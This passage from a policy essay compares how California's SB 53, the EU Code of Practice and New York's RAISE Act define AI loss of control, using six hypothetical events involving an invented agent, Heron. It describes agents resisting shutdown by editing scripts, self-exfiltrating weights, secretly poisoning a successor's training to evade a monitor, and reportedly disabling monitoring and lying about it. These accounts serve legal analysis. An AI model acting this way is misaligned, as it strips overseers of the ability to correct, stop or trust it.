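The yearly review under section 22757.14 of SB 53 covers only the terms that determine whom and what the state regulates, not "catastrophic risk" or "critical safety incident". The Next Web's statement that the state must revisit the law every year is therefore too broad. If lawmakers think the Hugging Face intrusion should have been reportable, they will have to change the definition on their own initiative.

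### Penalties and good faith

Only the attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53. The maximum is $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and an earlier version of the bill had set it at $10 million for catastrophic incidents, according to the San Francisco Public Press. A large developer can face a penalty for:

- failing to publish or send a required document;
- making a false or misleading statement that the act prohibits;
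- failing to report a critical safety incident;
- failing to follow its own framework.

The act doesn't specify how to count violations. If Heron's developer broke the same promise in its framework during 40 training runs, the maximum penalty could be $1 million or $40 million.

SB 53's penalty clause applies only to large developers, so the law sets no penalty for a smaller developer that fails to report a critical safety incident. The attorney general could probably still sue that developer under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful business practices.

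SB 53's good-faith defence covers only statements. It does not protect a developer that honestly but wrongly decided not to report an incident, or one that misunderstood its own framework. Such a developer would have to argue that the definition didn't apply or that the violation was minor. Vague wording helps developers most in these cases, because they can defend any plausible reading in court even without a good-faith defence.

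The first official opinion may also influence later ones. In August, an OES deputy director told lawmakers that the Hugging Face intrusion had not met the reporting threshold. This was not a legal ruling, and a court could still disagree, but it would be awkward for the attorney general to seek a penalty for a failure to report when another state office had publicly said the incident fell below the threshold.

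### Employees who raise the alarm

California has so few powers of inspection that it depends heavily on employees to reveal what companies don't report. The San Francisco Public Press found that early drafts of SB 53 protected any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer who raised concerns. Amendments between 2 and 5 September 2025 limited the act's special protection to employees who handle the risk of critical safety incidents. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, a group that co-sponsored the bill, said companies feared whistleblowers would expose trade secrets or take unfair advantage of broader protection.

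The act also protects a covered employee who reasonably believes that the company has violated it. For example, it would protect a safety engineer who reported that Heron's developer was ignoring its own framework, even if nobody had been hurt and no catastrophe was likely. The newspaper described the protection too narrowly when it reported that the act generally protects employees only after harm has occurred, except when they accurately predict a catastrophe.

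California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report violations of SB 53, but they lack SB 53's special protection for reporting a danger when the company may not have broken any law. This gap is serious for loss of control because the first person to see a model behaving strangely may be a researcher with no formal role in handling incidents.

SB 53 protects disclosures to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority to deal with the problem. The list does not include OES, outside evaluators or journalists. The general law may protect an employee who reports a violation to OES, but the omission is odd because OES receives incident reports.

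The protection is fairly strong for those who qualify. If an employee shows that a protected disclosure contributed to their firing, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have fired them anyway. Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports, send monthly updates to each employee who uses it, and share the disclosures with directors every quarter.

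The EU's general whistleblower directive now covers breaches of the AI Act, and it protects contractors, shareholders and job applicants as well as employees. It is unclear how much the directive would help an engineer in San Francisco, because a claim against an American employer would probably go to an American court.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

Attorney General Rob Bonta's office served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena on 30 September 2026. The office used its general investigative powers because SB 53 has no subpoena provision. On 16 November, Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court.

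California's suit against OpenAI is based on the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance, which concerns interference with rights that a community shares, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Attorney General's Office accused OpenAI of "knowingly developing and testing" advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

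Press accounts of the complaint do not list SB 53 among these grounds. It could still be relevant, because breaking another statute can make a business practice "unlawful" under the Unfair Competition Law. But the state has good reasons not to rely on it. SB 53 provides only for penalties, whereas Bonta also wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. He can also win on the two pleaded grounds without proving a catastrophic risk or a bodily injury.

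The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. "Lost control" has its everyday meaning here. SB 53 makes a loss of control reportable only if it causes death or injury, and no account of the complaint mentions either. OpenAI may therefore not have had to report any of these incidents as a loss of control under SB 53.

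Some of the incidents might qualify under the fourth kind, which covers deception of the developer. According to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, the complaint cites OpenAI's disclosure that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. If those agents deceived OpenAI, their conduct is closer to the fourth kind than the Hugging Face intrusion was, because they were not taking part in a test. The state would still have to show that the deception demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk.

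The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. The total could be far higher if the court counted every person who received a misleading statement, as California courts have sometimes done. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than either amount.

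OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published, its stronger safeguards, and a new framework for identifying agents that act against the company's instructions or goals. He said OpenAI had cooperated with the attorney general and would continue to.

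The point about other labs helps OpenAI somewhat against the nuisance claim, because OpenAI can argue that it took the same care as its competitors. The complaint warns of agents interfering with power grids and hospitals, but the intrusion did neither, so much of the alleged danger to the public has not yet happened. Pusateri's argument is much weaker against the charge of misleading the public, because a court can compare what OpenAI said about its safety with what it knew at the time, whatever other companies were doing. But staying silent about 50 or more incidents is not automatically deceptive, so the state will need to identify statements that the silence made misleading.

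### Can California verify what it doesn't see?

The most detailed defence of SB 53's approach is *Trust but Verify*, which the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, published on 10 November 2026. Singer and colleagues argue that if lawmakers regulate a fast-changing technology too early, they may entrench rules that don't work, but if they wait too long, they leave the public exposed to serious risks. Under SB 53, companies design their own safeguards, because they have most of the expertise, and disclose the evidence behind them. The state then uses this evidence to check the companies' claims and write better laws.

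On this view, it is acceptable for developers to interpret "catastrophic risk" for themselves at first. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each publish a different threshold, lawmakers can see which work before making any of them compulsory. An early statutory test might have been as poor as xAI's honesty score and much harder to replace.

The Carnegie report discloses that several of its contributors have since moved to organisations with a stake in the law. One of its writers now works at OES, another works at Anthropic, and a member of its advisory group has joined OpenAI. These moves don't make the argument wrong, but they show how few people have the expertise to check these companies without having worked for them or for the state.

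Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, made the main objection in November 2025. It argued that SB 53 offers "no systematic way to verify compliance", so enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The group also quoted the governor's expert report, which introduced the phrase "trust but verify" and warned that "transparency alone is insufficient".

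Events in 2026 largely support the objection. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of leaving out risk tiers because OpenAI's promise and its system cards were public. Nobody outside OpenAI could make a similar comparison for incidents the company had not disclosed. If the complaint is accurate, the state learned of more than 50 such incidents only because investigators asked, and they asked because Hugging Face had noticed a break-in.

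The lawsuit also shows that California can verify a company's claims once it has a reason to. Singer and colleagues accept that this is not enough, and say that the state needs better ways to evaluate models and must make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents. Lawmakers could partly meet these needs, without auditing every developer, if they required companies to record each decision not to report a suspected loss of control and let OES inspect the records and the logs behind them.

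## Both definitions applied to the same six events

The Code and SB 53 define risks rather than events, but a reader can still use an event to test how precise the definitions are. For the Code, the reader can check whether people have lost one of the abilities it names, and for SB 53, whether a model has evaded the control of its developer or user. If neither has happened, the event may still be good evidence that one of them could.

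The table leaves aside SB 53's harm threshold.

| Event | Loss of control under the Code? | Evading control under SB 53? | Deciding words |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model resists shutdown in a test and hurts no one | Yes, as evidence of the risk | Probably, if it works around the stop command | "Reliably"; "evading" |
| A model copies its weights to an outside server and no harm follows | Yes | Yes | "Shut down"; "control" |
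| An agent does $2 billion of damage on a user's orders while its developer could still stop it | No | Probably not, unless it got past the developer's safeguards | "Ability"; "developer or user" |
| A company comes to depend on a model it can no longer afford to switch off | Unclear | No | "Ability"; "evading" |
| Someone modifies a freely downloadable model, which then acts against its developer's wishes | Probably not, while that person controls it | Unclear | "Humans"; "its frontier developer" |
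| A model used internally quietly corrupts the training of its successor | Yes | Probably | "Direct"; "evading" |

Only the agent that does $2 billion of damage clearly exceeds SB 53's harm threshold, but a person directs it throughout. It could still pose a catastrophic risk under the act's separate clause on unsupervised cyberattacks and crimes.

### Where the two texts mostly agree

Suppose testers tell Heron, the invented coding agent, to stop, and in five of 100 runs it edits the shutdown script and keeps working. The testers can still shut Heron down by cutting the power. But the Code covers the risk of losing the ability to shut it down, and the five failures suggest that the normal method isn't reliable.

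Careful readers might disagree about why Heron kept working. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a research survey led by Yoshua Bengio, describes experiments in which models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about their actions. One reader would see resistance to control, and another would see a model following its strongest instruction. Testers could largely settle this by rerunning the test after telling Heron that a stop command overrides its task. Under SB 53, editing the script looks like evasion, but openly refusing to stop might not be.

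The Code is clearer about a model that copies its weights to an outside server. The glossary by Samwald and colleagues lists a model's "self-exfiltration" among "insider threats", alongside disgruntled employees and industrial spies. Humans can still shut down the copy if the server's owner deletes it, but the owner must first know about the copy and be able to find it. According to the research agenda *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), some agents already earn cryptocurrency to keep themselves running. If a copy of Heron paid for its server this way, the owner might mistake it for an ordinary customer.

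For the agent that does $2 billion of damage, readers could disagree about what "could still stop it" means. If Heron wipes a bank's records in eight minutes and its developer's monitoring takes 20 minutes to raise an alert, the developer could not realistically use its off switch in time. It seems better to call this slow monitoring than a loss of the ability to shut Heron down reliably, because the user was directing Heron and could have stopped it at any point. Either way, a signatory would have to consider such an attack under cyber offence.

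Suppose Heron prepares training data for the next model and slips in examples that teach it to ignore a certain monitor. Staff can no longer reliably direct the successor, which fits the Code's definition, but the problem is hard to notice and they believe they still can. Heron has also got around its developer's oversight, which is probably enough for SB 53's clause. If Heron had mislabelled the data by mistake, the successor would be just as hard to direct, but it would be difficult to call the mistake "evading".

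Such deliberate sabotage is also a strong candidate for SB 53's fourth kind of critical safety incident, because Heron deceives its developer outside any test. The developer would still have to find that the sabotage materially increased catastrophic risk. The sabotage is arguably also an unauthorised modification of a frontier model's weights, but SB 53 requires developers to report such a modification only if it results in death or injury.

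### A model too costly to switch off

This is the hardest event to classify under the Code. Suppose a parcel company hands its routing, customs paperwork and staffing to Heron and dismisses the dispatchers who used to do the work. An administrator could cut off Heron in a minute, but the company would then lose $3 million a day for the eight months it would need to rebuild the old team. That is about $720 million, more than the company is worth.

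On a narrow reading, the company still has the ability to shut Heron down but has good reasons not to. The eight sources of risk in the Code's definition support this reading, because they all concern what models do or tend to do, not how much customers depend on them. Companies also depend on electricity and banks, and that dependence isn't usually called loss of control.

On a broader reading, an ability hardly counts if using it would bankrupt its owner. Recital (i) of the Code's safety chapter gives this reading some support, because it calls for "purposive interpretation" to keep the chapter effective and "future-proof". The Code's wider list of risk sources also includes the level of human oversight and the number of businesses using a model.

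The narrow reading fits better when only a single parcel company depends on Heron. Heron still follows instructions, its developer can still shut it down, and one firm's bad planning is not a systemic risk. The broader reading is much stronger if hospitals, banks and grid operators across the EU all rely on Heron and have no substitute. Even the developer might then be unable to switch it off responsibly, and the Commission might hesitate to use its power to recall the model. The Code doesn't specify where between these two cases dependence becomes loss of control.

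SB 53 is easier to apply here. Heron hasn't evaded anyone, so the control-evasion clause doesn't apply. It might have applied if Heron had recommended dismissing the dispatchers to make itself harder to replace.

Researchers disagree about dependence too. The International AI Safety Report calls it "passive" loss of control and mostly covers it elsewhere, under risks to human autonomy. The Singapore Consensus says loss of control could happen gradually as AI systems gain economic, cultural and governmental influence. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control from public information, also accepts that loss of control can build up through dependence. One policy practitioner interviewed for that paper called the term "poorly defined to date".

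*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) offers the most useful way to describe the parcel company's position. It defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. The company can still deliver parcels, but it has lost much of its freedom to choose a different way of working. On this definition, it has lost some control even though Heron obeys every instruction. However, this would make a poor legal definition without some threshold. Chin and colleagues say that the potential for losing control in their sense has existed for a long time.

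### A modified copy of a downloadable model

SB 53's wording is least clear for models that anyone can download and change. This case is realistic because the best downloadable models are only three to 12 months behind the frontier, according to the Singapore Consensus.

Suppose Heron's developer publishes its weights under a licence that forbids hacking. A stranger spends a few thousand dollars retraining Heron to remove its refusals, then uses it to break into banks. Under the Code, this is probably not a loss of control, because the stranger can direct, modify and shut down the copy. The answer would change if "humans" in the Code's definition meant the developer, or if the copy began to spread and the stranger could not stop it.

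The developer would have to consider the stranger's version either way. The Code's glossary defines a model to include versions with few or no safeguards, and its list of risk sources includes how easily people can remove a model's guardrails. A signatory would probably assess the bank break-ins under cyber offence.

One uncertainty under SB 53 is whether the modified model has evaded its developer's control. The developer gave up direct control by publishing the weights, and acting against someone's wishes is not the same as evading their control. Heron's built-in refusals could count as a form of control, but the stranger, not Heron, removed them.

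It is also unclear who "its frontier developer" is after the change. The stranger used only a tiny fraction of the computation that makes someone a frontier developer under SB 53, so either the original company is still the frontier developer or the modified model doesn't have one. The first reading makes more sense because lawmakers evidently expected people to change models after release. In the text that AGORA reproduces, "deploy" includes making a model available to others for "modification".

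A New York memo also suggests that developers must sometimes report incidents involving models that an unaffiliated third party has modified. Governor Kathy Hochul issued the memo when she signed the state's AI safety law in December 2025. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes its statement that a developer's report on such an incident may describe the limits of what the developer knows. This would be pointless if developers never had to report incidents with modified models. The memo doesn't bind a California court, but New York has since adopted California's definitions, so the memo is one of the few official hints about how to read them.

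On balance, Heron's developer remains responsible for assessing catastrophic risks from the modified version, but a copy that does what the stranger wants has not evaded control. A cautious developer would cover this case in its framework anyway, since doing so would add little work.

### Definitions that require control to be gone for good

The International AI Safety Report's definition is much narrower than the Code's, although Bengio helped to write both. It requires AI systems to be operating "outside of anyone's control", and regaining control to be "either extremely costly or impossible". The word "anyone" excludes the modified copy of Heron, since the stranger controls it. Of the six events, only the model that copies its weights could easily qualify, and only if nobody could find the copy or if removing it were extremely costly.

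The previous edition required that there be "no clear path to regaining control". Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the testing organisation Apollo Research, pointed out that this left open whether an event would count as loss of control if recovery were possible but very costly. The 2026 wording makes clear that it would.

In August 2026, the Singapore Consensus repeated the report's finding that current capabilities were insufficient for a loss of control. In November, California's complaint alleged that OpenAI had admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times. Both statements can be true, because the finding uses the narrow definition and the complaint uses the phrase in its everyday sense. OpenAI regained control, so the incidents fall outside the narrow definition.

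*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the report's definition for emergency planning because that definition covers only catastrophic and existential cases, which need a more urgent response. This is a good reason for planners, but the definition would work badly as a trigger for incident reports because a regulator would hear about an event only when there was little anyone could do.

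### Grading by severity and persistence

Stix and colleagues propose degrees of loss of control instead of choosing between a broad definition and a narrow one. Their two scales are severity, which depends on how many people an event affects and how badly, and persistence, which depends on how hard the harm is to interrupt.

| Grade | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm or inconvenience, below about $1.4 billion |
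| Bounded loss of control | Great damage that people can contain, though perhaps at great cost |
| Strict loss of control | The most severe and permanent outcomes, such as human extinction |

The review covered 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four published definitions, including the Code's. The economic cost could be estimated for 12 of these. The $1.4 billion threshold is the $1 billion that a US government assessment of national-level risks used for cyberattacks on data in 2011, adjusted for inflation.

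They then turned each cost into a score from 0 to 100:

score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

A cost of $550 trillion, their figure for extinction, scores 100. The $1.4 billion line scores 62, and the agent that does $2 billion of damage scores 63, which puts it just inside the middle grade on cost alone. But cost doesn't show whether anyone lost control, so the scale still needs a definition of loss of control to determine which events belong on it.

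The method also works poorly for the model that copies itself and sits idle. This event should score high on persistence, because the copy may be impossible to recover, and low on severity, because it has hurt nobody. Stix and colleagues used the same cost estimate for both scales, which they considered roughly equivalent for their 12 scenarios. That is fair for disasters, but a single estimate can't show that the idle copy is high on one scale and low on the other.

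The cheapest of the 12 scenarios would cost about $30 billion, so all 12 are well above the lowest grade. The Hugging Face intrusion would be in that lowest grade, at least based on the damage disclosed so far. Regulators have so far had to deal with much smaller events than the disasters researchers have mostly written about.

Stix and colleagues say the Code's wording arguably already covers some of these small events. Their examples include a model that cheats on a test and a coding agent that wiped a company's production database after being told to change nothing. They also warn that the lack of a clear, common definition could lead to "crying wolf" over events that fall short of loss of control. The Code's good-faith rule should exclude the most trivial cases, but it doesn't specify how a company should rank the others.

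Grading events by severity could help with this, because a law could then keep a broad definition but require only an internal record of a Deviation and reserve urgent reports for anything worse. The idle copy shows that such a law would need to grade persistence separately. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes a different scheme with five warning levels. The levels start at normal operation with no sign of loss of control, so the scheme is designed to track warning signs before any damage occurs.

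### New York's RAISE Act, before and after

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, originally drew its line at evidence of danger. The text that lawmakers first passed is in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025). It defined "critical harm" as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from weapons of mass destruction or from certain crimes that a model commits without meaningful human intervention. A developer had to report a "safety incident" within 72 hours, but an incident didn't have to cause any harm. It was enough for one of these to give "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm":

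- a model acting on its own, other than at a user's request;
- the theft, malicious use, accidental release or escape of a model's weights;
- the critical failure of controls, including limits on the ability to modify a model;
- unauthorised use of a model.

The original act also required each developer to describe how it tested whether a model could "evade the control of its large developer or user". SB 53 has almost the same phrase but doesn't expressly require such a test.

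The next table applies these other definitions to the six events.

| Event | International AI Safety Report 2026 | Stix and colleagues | RAISE Act as first passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resists shutdown in a test | No | Deviation at most | Yes, if it shows increased risk |
| Copies its weights | Only if recovery is extremely costly or impossible | Deviation by cost, though possibly very persistent | Yes, if it shows increased risk |
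| Does $2 billion of damage on orders | No | Bounded by cost, if it is a loss of control at all | Yes, if it acted without meaningful intervention and its conduct amounted to a listed crime |
| Too costly to switch off | No, because the loss is passive | Outside their study | No |
| Modified by a stranger | No, while the stranger controls it | Depends on the damage | Arguably, as malicious or unauthorised use |
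| Corrupts its successor | Not yet | Deviation until the successor does serious harm | Yes, if it shows increased risk |

New York's original wording covers more of the events than the other two definitions. Alexandra Tsalidis of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from technology, defended this approach in an interview with the San Francisco Public Press, calling the theft or escape of weights "a huge, huge red flag" that could signal a loss of control. Her argument is strong because a copy that escapes in March might not do damage until June, and reporting the escape right away would give the state three months to look for it.

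But companies could still disagree about what counts as "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk." If Heron ignores a stop command in five of 100 test runs, one company might report it as a failure of controls. Another might argue that it had always expected some failures, so the result demonstrated no increase in risk.

Hochul signed the final version of New York's law on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amending bill, published by the New York State Senate (2026), replaced the original wording with California's definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident, word for word. A model that copies itself to an outside server and hurts no one is therefore no longer reportable in New York, unless it also deceived its developer in a way that materially increased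 catastrophic risk. New York's original definition of an incident was more useful, but Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that the change may make it easier for large developers to comply with several states' laws.

New York's law still differs from California's in some ways. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, rather than California's 15 days, and requires them to describe their safety measures "in detail". A new office in the Department of Financial Services can make rules to implement the law and consider additional reporting requirements. From 2028, the office's yearly report must include any updates it recommends to the law. These could cover the definition of catastrophic risk, which California's yearly review does not cover.

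### Do vague words keep a law usable?

Supporters of flexible wording argue that lawmakers can't predict how AI will go wrong. "We don't really know what the harms are going to be," Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, a co-sponsor of SB 53, told the San Francisco Public Press. The California State Assembly's July 2025 analysis noted that the bill did not "prescribe any particular standards" for developers' safety plans.

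OpenAI's message board illustrates their point. A lawmaker trying to list every form of loss of control in 2024 would probably have included a model copying itself, but not hundreds of agents leaving notes for one another on a shared server. The phrase "reliably direct" covers both. A precise rule can also be easy to game. If a law required models to obey 99% of stop commands on a named test, developers could train their models to pass that test without making them any easier to stop in other situations.

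The argument against vague wording is that it lets each company set its own standard. One developer might decide that "reliably" means obeying 999 of every 1,000 stop commands, and another might settle for 950. The second would tolerate 50 times as many failures, but both could claim to follow the Code. The less careful company would also save time and money, which puts pressure on the more careful one to lower its standard.

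Supporters of flexibility are right about the general wording, but their argument doesn't require that developers alone decide what it means. The argument is strongest if a public body can interpret the definition as AI changes, and the three jurisdictions differ on this. The Code must be read in line with the AI Office's guidance on the AI Act, so the Office can narrow signatories' choices. New York's new office can make rules.

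California has no equivalent. An early version of SB 53 would have let the attorney general change by regulation which developers the law covered, but lawmakers removed this power to address opponents' concerns, according to a later California State Assembly analysis. OES can make rules about which federal standards may replace California's reporting duties, but SB 53 gives it no express power to interpret "evading the control".

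A regulator could keep the general wording and publish worked examples. It could state, for instance, whether a model has evaded control if a hosting company can still delete the copy, or how often a model may ignore a stop command before people can no longer reliably shut it down. Developers would know more about their duties, and the regulator could revise the examples each year without a new law. The AI Office could do this now, and New York's office could do so once its law takes effect in January. California would probably have to amend SB 53 first.
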